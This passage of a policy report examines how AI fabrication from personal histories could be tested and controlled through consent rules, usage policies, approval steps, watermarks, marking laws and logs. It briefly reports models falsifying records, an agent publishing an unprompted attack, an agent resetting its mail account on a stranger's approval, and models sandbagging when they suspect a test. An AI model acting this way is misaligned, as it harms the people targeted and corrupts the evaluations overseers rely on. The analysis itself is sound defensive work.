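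A third version should give the model only what a friend of the volunteer can type in from memory, as happened in the documented cases of framing. An assistant that searches a mailbox adds to that threat only if it does better than a friend working from memory.

The researchers would have to record refusals separately, because if the model refused more often when it had the history, the finished messages with and without it would cover different sets of claims. A developer could avoid this by testing an internal version of the model without refusal training.

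Suppose judges believe 50% of fabrications made from public information and 60% of those made from the volunteer's history. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgments needed in each arm (version of the test) is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection, called power. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 judgments per arm would be enough if the judgments were independent.

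Judgments about the same volunteer would not be independent, because some volunteers are easier to imitate than others. Ten judgments about one volunteer therefore provide less information than one judgment about each of ten. The standard correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of judgments per volunteer in each arm and r is the correlation between them. With ten judgments and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The table shows approximate numbers for three effect sizes.

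| Rise in belief | Judgments per arm, all independent | Judgments per arm, ten per volunteer | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 1,570 | 2,970 | 300 |
| 50% to 60% | 390 | 740 | 74 |
| 50% to 70% | 90 | 180 | 18 |

The correlation of 0.1 is a guess. Using the same volunteers in both arms would cancel out some of the differences between people, so the true requirement might be lower.

Finding judges who know the volunteers may be the hardest part. The IMPersona chat study recruited about ten acquaintances for each person imitated. At that ratio, a test with 74 volunteers would need about 740 acquaintances, if each judged one fabrication from each arm and every fabrication they saw was about a different claim. A smaller study could detect a large uplift, but a null result from 18 volunteers would be weak evidence against a rise of five or ten points.

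### Consent, deception and invented histories

A volunteer can consent to the use of their own messages, but their mailbox also contains messages from people who haven't consented. Researchers could ask the most frequent correspondents for permission and remove everyone else's messages, though this would lose some of the detail they want to test. They would need to keep the message histories on isolated machines and delete them afterward.

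Friends who act as judges will be more suspicious than usual if they know that half of the claims are false, and the test will then understate the risk. But if they don't know that any are false, the researchers are deceiving them about someone they care about. A reasonable compromise would be to get their consent for a study that may include false information. Even a prompt correction may not fully remove a false belief, which is a good reason to use only trivial claims and avoid crimes, affairs or illness. However, fabrications about those subjects are the most dangerous, and a test that uses claims about coffee can't show how a detective would respond to a false alibi for murder.

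Publishing the method in full could also help people misuse it. Zugecova and colleagues withheld their prompts and the code that generated the articles, and offered the articles only on request for noncommercial research. These restrictions make the work harder to repeat. Researchers testing data uplift could publish the statistics and the design while sharing the fabrications only with vetted groups.

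Invented histories avoid most of these problems, and they work reasonably well for measuring refusals. They are much worse for measuring whether people would believe a fabrication, because an invented person has no friends who could notice that a message doesn't sound right. They also tend to be tidier than a real mailbox, which contains canceled plans, private jokes and relatives with several nicknames. Any of these details could improve a fabrication or expose it.

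An invented person also has no outside records, so investigators could check a false alibi only against the phone logs and camera footage that the researchers had thought to create. Software could still count how often a fabrication contradicted the person's invented emails, which would be an easy way to test whether a model can keep its story consistent.

### What companies and governments test

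Large AI companies publish frameworks describing the dangerous abilities they look for before releasing a model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if, over the course of its interactions, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

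A false alibi would probably fall outside this threshold, because the detective who believes it may never have interacted with the model and one failed investigation is not harm on a severe scale. Tailored disinformation fits the threshold better if the reader is talking to the model, but less well if the model only writes a message for someone else to send.

A test of fabrication should separate ability from willingness, much as Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation do. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers measured efficacy, meaning whether the model changed people's minds, and propensity, meaning how often it used manipulative tactics. The models used these tactics most when explicitly told to. Success in one area, such as finance, did not predict success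 in another, such as health, so results on manipulation are weak evidence about how well a model could forge an alibi. King says tests of audio, video, images and agents will come next.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer tracks persuasion as a category of risk. The first version, from December 2023, tracked four categories, including persuasion, while the 2025 version tracks three. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

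The same article quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objecting that the new framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models. This criticism matters more for fabrication because fine-tuning on a person's messages produced the most convincing imitations in the IMPersona study. Testing only the original model could therefore miss much of the risk.

In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal compliance document that describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks under California law and systemic risks under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

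Anthropic also has two frameworks. Its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. According to a summary from the same month (Anthropic, 2026), the policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework, which does cover manipulation, to meet California's law and other regulations. The company also tests for ordinary misuse, including fraud, with help from outside experts. These tests could cover forged evidence, but the summary doesn't mention it.

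The British government's work comes closest to the problem because it starts from crimes. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes formal measurements of how much AI helps criminals, including with realistic audio, video and images. Experts also pose as criminals using the systems, and the institute analyzes anonymized usage data for signs of misuse. The piece mentions impersonation scams but not fabrication from a victim's or suspect's personal history. The institute already works with government experts on serious crime, who might be able to supply the trained judges needed to test data uplift.

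None of these four organizations appears to have published a test of fabrication from personal data, though they may have run one privately. Their focus on severe harm is defensible, since testing for false alibis would take time away from testing for biological weapons risks. But a model could pass every published test of manipulation and still be very good at writing a false alibi from someone's calendar.

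### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognizes a test may refuse requests it would otherwise accept, as the blackmail experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests. It might also hide what it can do by intentionally underperforming, known as sandbagging, which OpenAI lists as a subject for further research. Google DeepMind tracks whether models are aware enough of their situation and stealthy enough to get around basic oversight.

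If a model deliberately performs worse when a request looks like a test, it could distort measurements of data uplift, which is how much user data improves the model's fabrications. A volunteer's real mailbox looks like ordinary use, but a request with a few public facts and no history may look like a test. If the model then wrote a deliberately weak fabrication from the public facts, the mailbox would appear to help more than it did. Invented mailboxes could make user data appear to help less than it does, by leading the model to treat the request as a test only when it had the history.

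Researchers can check the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but such suspicions may not appear there. They could also put the public information into a realistic mailbox full of unrelated messages, so that both versions of the task look equally natural. Data from real use provides another check on refusals, since real users aren't running a test, but it rarely shows whether a claim was false or whether anyone believed it.

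## Controls when a system is deployed

Tests before release estimate what a model might do, but the model's provider can also intervene while people use it. When an employee asks an assistant to write a false hospital excuse, the provider's rules may forbid the request and the model may refuse it. If the model writes the message, the software can hold it until someone approves it, or hide a watermark in the text. Afterward, the provider can ban the employee's account or give the account's records to investigators.

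### What the rules forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits extortion, deceptive information about a person, and falsified documents such as financial or employment records. It also bars users from impersonating a real person to mislead others about who wrote something, and from compiling a dossier on someone to harass or harm them. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on November 20 bans deceit, fraud, impersonation and defamation. It also bans using someone's likeness or voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity."

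Neither policy names false alibis or forged evidence, but their general bans cover both. Anthropic also holds users responsible for what their agents do through tools and browsers. Under such a rule, the operator of the MJ Rathbun agent would be responsible for the attack on Scott Shambaugh even if the agent wrote and published it unprompted.

A rule stops a fabrication only if the model or the company can recognize it, and the hospital excuse looks like an honest message. OpenAI (2025) described a similar problem with hackers. Its models consistently refused openly malicious requests, so the hackers mostly made harmless-looking ones and probably misused the results elsewhere. Such rules apply to all three forms of fabrication. Researchers have measured how often models refuse, but those rates don't show how many people a written rule deters from asking.

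### Consent to a cloned voice or face

A voice-cloning service can ask the speaker to read a randomly chosen sentence aloud, then compare that voice with the recording the user wants to clone. A forger who has only an old voicemail won't have a recording of that sentence but could generate one with a different cloning tool, so the service also has to recognize synthetic speech. Asking users to tick a box confirming that they have permission doesn't stop anyone who is willing to lie.

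A good consent check would make it harder to frame someone with a fake recording like the one of Eric Eiswert, the Maryland principal. It wouldn't prevent a user from faking an alibi with his own likeness, because he would pass the check. OpenAI's policy requires consent but doesn't describe a check or include data on how often one catches an impostor, so it is uncertain how much a check would help.

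The policy is also unclear about people who can't consent because they are dead, such as Christopher Pelkey. It might not forbid the video of him, which was openly labeled as AI and so may not have confused anyone about its authenticity.

Since December 2, the European Union has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban targets the kind of images that Jakob Ward made of Paris Shears, although that happened in England, outside the EU.

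### Approval before an agent acts

An approval step holds an agent's message until a person has seen the exact text, the recipient and the account it will come from. If the agent changes anything afterward, the software should require a new approval. The software has to enforce this step, because an agent may skip it if its memory records that the user dislikes being asked. The approval also has to come from the owner. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, approval from someone else led an agent to reset its mail account.

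Approval mainly protects users from fabrications they didn't ask for. A woman whose agent is seeking a hotel refund might notice a false claim that the receptionist had promised one, especially if the software pointed out that nothing in her mailbox supported it. Approval wouldn't stop the employee, because he asked for the lie himself.

Human review can also protect the audience. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review AI recommendations in areas such as law and employment before anyone relies on them, and OpenAI bans automating high-stakes actions without human review. Under these policies, an employer could not let software suspend a worker over a forged screenshot unless a person reviewed the decision. But a reviewer who sees only the screenshot may be no better than the software at spotting the forgery.

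Anthropic makes an exception for some decisions that wholly favor the individual, such as paying an insurance claim, where the law allows it. This spares honest customers a delay, but it also means an insurer could pay out on a fabricated photograph of storm damage before any person had looked at it. Neither company says how many false messages or claims human review catches.

### Signed metadata

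Content credentials are signed metadata, usually in a format called C2PA. When a model produces an image, the AI company's software records which tool made it, computes a hash of the file, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the record or the file has changed since.

The forger can delete the record, though, which leaves an ordinary file. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, converting a file, re-saving it or taking a screenshot can strip the metadata. A screenshot is a new picture of what was on the screen, so it doesn't include the original file's metadata.

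A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, it consists of small changes to the pixels, which can survive a screenshot. United Nations University notes that Google's SynthID system marks text, photos, audio and video. Watermarks complement credentials, which give more precise information but are easier to remove.

### How a text watermark works

A language model can often choose between several words that would work equally well. After "The weather today was cold and," for example, it could write "grey" or "overcast," and it normally uses a random number to choose. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude instead uses a number calculated from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and test whether the word choices match it more often than expected by chance.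 Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

In a simplified version, the key gives every token a score of 0 or 1. About half the tokens in ordinary text score 1. Suppose that 60% do in watermarked text, because the model picks the higher-scoring word when more than one would fit. The chance that ordinary text would score as high by luck is then the chance of getting at least 60% heads when tossing a coin once for each token. The last column of the table assumes that someone's edits have lowered the share to 55%.

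| Length in tokens | Chance of a match by luck, unedited text | Chance of a match by luck, edited text |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 13% | 32% |
| 200 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 800 | Less than one in ten million | 0.3% |

The percentages are illustrative, but the effect of length is general. If editing removes half of the excess over 50%, a text must be four times as long to give the same confidence. A 30-word excuse to a manager is about 40 tokens, which is far too short for a reliable result.

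The details that make a personalized fabrication convincing also carry little of the watermark, because a model can't vary the name of a real ward or doctor. The watermark has to rely on the ordinary words in between.

Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but replacing every word will. It also says that paraphrasing, translating or mixing the text into other writing can defeat detection, but it doesn't say how often the watermark would survive if a forger did any of these. The measurements it cites are of the text's quality. For example, users' ratings did not change significantly when Google DeepMind added the watermark to some of Gemini's answers.

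### Short messages, screenshots and genuine text

Forged text messages like those in the Florida cases are among the hardest forgeries to mark, because they are too short for a text watermark and a screenshot carries no credential from the software that wrote the words. Marking is more promising for a long letter, because an examiner could type out the words from a screenshot and test them for a watermark.

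Access to the text detector is also limited. Anyone can use Anthropic's free tool to check a file for a credential, but the text detector is in a private preview, open to applications from groups such as police, regulators, journalists, researchers and schools. A manager or a worried mother can't use it to check a message before acting on it.

Readers can't conclude from a missing watermark that a person wrote the text, or from a watermark that the content is false. If an abuse victim asks Claude to translate her statement, the translation will carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word. The accused man could then cite the watermark as evidence that she invented the statement. She could rebut this with her original text, but only if she had kept it.

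The Pelkey case suggests that a visible label can correct a false belief about where a video came from without removing the video's emotional effect.

Marks are therefore most useful against framing and tailored disinformation that use generated images, video or audio. They can also expose a false alibi based on a generated photograph, if the forger leaves the marks in place.

### Marking laws

The EU, China and California all now require some form of marking.

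| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2, 2026, or December 2 for systems already on the market | September 1, 2025 | August 2, 2026 |
| Plain text | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Main duty on AI companies | Machine-readable marks and a means of detecting them | Visible labels in many cases, and hidden labels in file metadata | Hidden marks, a visible label if the user wants one, and a free detection tool |
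| Still to come | Shared watermark detection by February 2, 2027 | Guidance for agents and digital humans | Duties for platforms in 2027 and camera makers in 2028 |

The EU's duties come from Article 50 of its AI Act. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), an amending law adopted in June gave older systems four more months to comply. That extension has just expired. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes a voluntary code that sets out how companies can comply. Under the code, most content should carry two layers of marking, but text of fewer than 200 tokens (about 150 words) doesn't need a watermark. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, defends the threshold by arguing that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts.

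The code's signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but xAI and DeepSeek aren't on the list published by the European Commission (2026). In the tests by Lynch and colleagues, these two companies' models were the most likely to falsify records. The law applies to both companies in Europe whether or not they sign.

In July, the European Commission (2026) adopted guidelines on which agent activity the law covers. An agent's output needs a mark if people will see it, but a browser action or a message that only another agent reads does not. A false claim that spreads among agents would therefore need no mark until it reached a person. Agents should also disclose whom they are acting for under the guidelines, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). The MJ Rathbun agent disclosed that it was an AI, but its operator stayed anonymous.

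Barnes & Thornburg explain that a separate duty to label AI-written text openly generally covers only published text on matters of public interest, and that it does not apply if someone legally responsible for the publication has genuinely reviewed the text. The duty would not cover a private message to one reader.

China's rules go further in some respects. The central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) prohibit anyone from maliciously removing or faking a label, and require platforms to check files for hidden labels. These hidden labels are stored as metadata, which makes them the easiest kind to strip. Yu Yonghe, an official at the internet regulator, explained in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* that the regulator relied on metadata because watermarking was too complex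 for many smaller platforms.

Yu reported that AI services had labeled more than 150 billion items in the first four months and that platforms had added warnings to more than 220 million. In a survey, 60% of respondents said the labels helped them identify AI content. Yu also said the system had reduced the space for false information, but these figures measure labeling activity and people's opinions of it, not whether people believed fewer falsehoods.

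California's law was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but the legislature delayed it by seven months. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that the law applies to services with more than a million monthly users and carries penalties of $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. In August the legislature was considering SB 1000, a bill that would remove the user threshold and drop the requirement to offer a visible label.

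### Finding abusive accounts

Companies also look for misuse across many conversations, which works best against people who reuse the same methods. Lawyers Weekly reported that OpenAI banned accounts behind at least six fake law firms. The firms offered to recover money people had lost in earlier scams and charged them bogus fees. The scammers reused some invented attorneys, which gave investigators a pattern to follow.

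Most of the tailoring in these reports is cruder than exploiting the knowledge that someone has already lost money to a scam. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an investment scam that often targeted American men in their 40s who worked in medicine. The scammers approached them by replying to their public social media posts about golf, which required no access to anyone's mailbox.

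ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, which showed OpenAI that the effort was much larger. The information a company gets from such requests may be more useful than the refusal itself.

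A false alibi may appear in a single conversation that resembles thousands of honest ones. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 involves a personalized fabrication, and that a monitoring program flags 90% of these and 0.1% of the rest. In ten million conversations, it would flag 90 fabrications and about 10,000 honest conversations. Reviewers would have to read more than 100 honest users' messages about personal matters, such as a sick parent or a missed shift, for every fabrication they found.

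Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. That total covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many accounts were involved in fraud or extortion against particular people. Nor does it show how many banned users opened another account or moved to another service. OpenAI sometimes rates the reach of an operation it has disrupted, but it said of one that there was too little evidence to assess the impact of the operation's attempts to deceive people directly. Account bans probably do most to interrupt organized fraud and tailored disinformation, but nobody outside the companies can tell from these reports how many people the bans protect.

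### Records for investigators

Police can use a watermark to establish that Claude probably helped write a forged letter, but the watermark doesn't identify the user or the conversation. To find the author, police would need the company to search its stored chats, or they would need to start with a suspect's phone, as they did in Darron Lee's case. Useful records would include the time of each request, the files the model used, and any approval an agent received before it sent something.

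The law rarely requires such records. The EU code leaves internal logging optional. China requires companies to keep logs for at least six months when a user asks for content without a visible label. This rule targets the cases where deception is most likely, but it also applies to honest users, such as a designer who wants an unlabeled image.

If a company kept every conversation for a year to help catch a few forgers, it would create an archive of personal history that an intruder could use to write more convincing forgeries. Keeping only a log of an agent's actions, without the conversation behind them, would reduce this risk. The company could also keep a fingerprint of each output, such as a hash, and compare it with that of a disputed file. An exact fingerprint stops matching if someone changes a single character, while a looser one still matches after some edits but produces more false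 matches.

These substitutes would lose evidence that sometimes matters. Prosecutors in Lee's case rely on what he asked, which a fingerprint of the answers would not reveal. A reasonable compromise would be to delete most chats quickly but preserve particular ones if police or an accused person promptly makes a legal request. Records can expose a false alibi or an attempt to frame someone after the fact. They may also deter some people, though how many is unknown.

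### Fiction, training and security tests

Novelists, law teachers and security testers have legitimate reasons to want realistic fakes. A law teacher may need a forged text thread for a mock trial, and a company may need a convincing phishing email to test its staff. Anthropic exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction from its ban on impersonation, and allows security testing that the system's owner has authorized. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners. The EU code has special provisions for labeling artistic and satirical work.

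Labeling solves most of the problem for fiction and teaching, because a mock exhibit works just as well with invented people and the word "fictional" across the top. A forger could make the same request and crop out the label, so a model should still be cautious when the request names a real person or copies their actual messages. That caution would burden some satirists, who usually write about real people, but they seldom need a believable screenshot from a politician's phone.

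A visible label would defeat the purpose of a phishing test. The company running the test can prove that it controls the email domain and limit the messages to its own staff, and the AI provider can keep a record of the exception to labeling. A stranger who merely claims to be a tester couldn't prove control of the domain.

### Open-weight models

Most of these controls depend on a company that runs the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, has no account that a company could suspend, and decides which logs to keep. They also control the software that chooses each word, so they can turn off a watermark like Claude's.

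From January 1, 2027, California will partly address this by barring websites that distribute AI systems from knowingly offering ones that don't put the required hidden marks in their output. The rule won't affect copies people have already downloaded, and the law doesn't cover text.

Controls on hosted services still matter because many people use whatever is convenient. The woman in St. Petersburg who invented an intruder used ChatGPT to make a picture of him, and Lee allegedly asked it his questions. But hosted services also leave records that investigators can find, so known cases probably overrepresent these services. A careful forger using an open-weight model on his own computer would be harder to discover.

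Signing genuine photographs helps regardless of which model a forger used. From 2028, cameras and recorders sold in California must let users include provenance data in what they capture. A signed photograph from the hospital would support an honest employee's account, although someone could still use a signing camera to photograph a fake on a screen. For years, many honest people will have only an older phone, so a missing signature should count for little against them.
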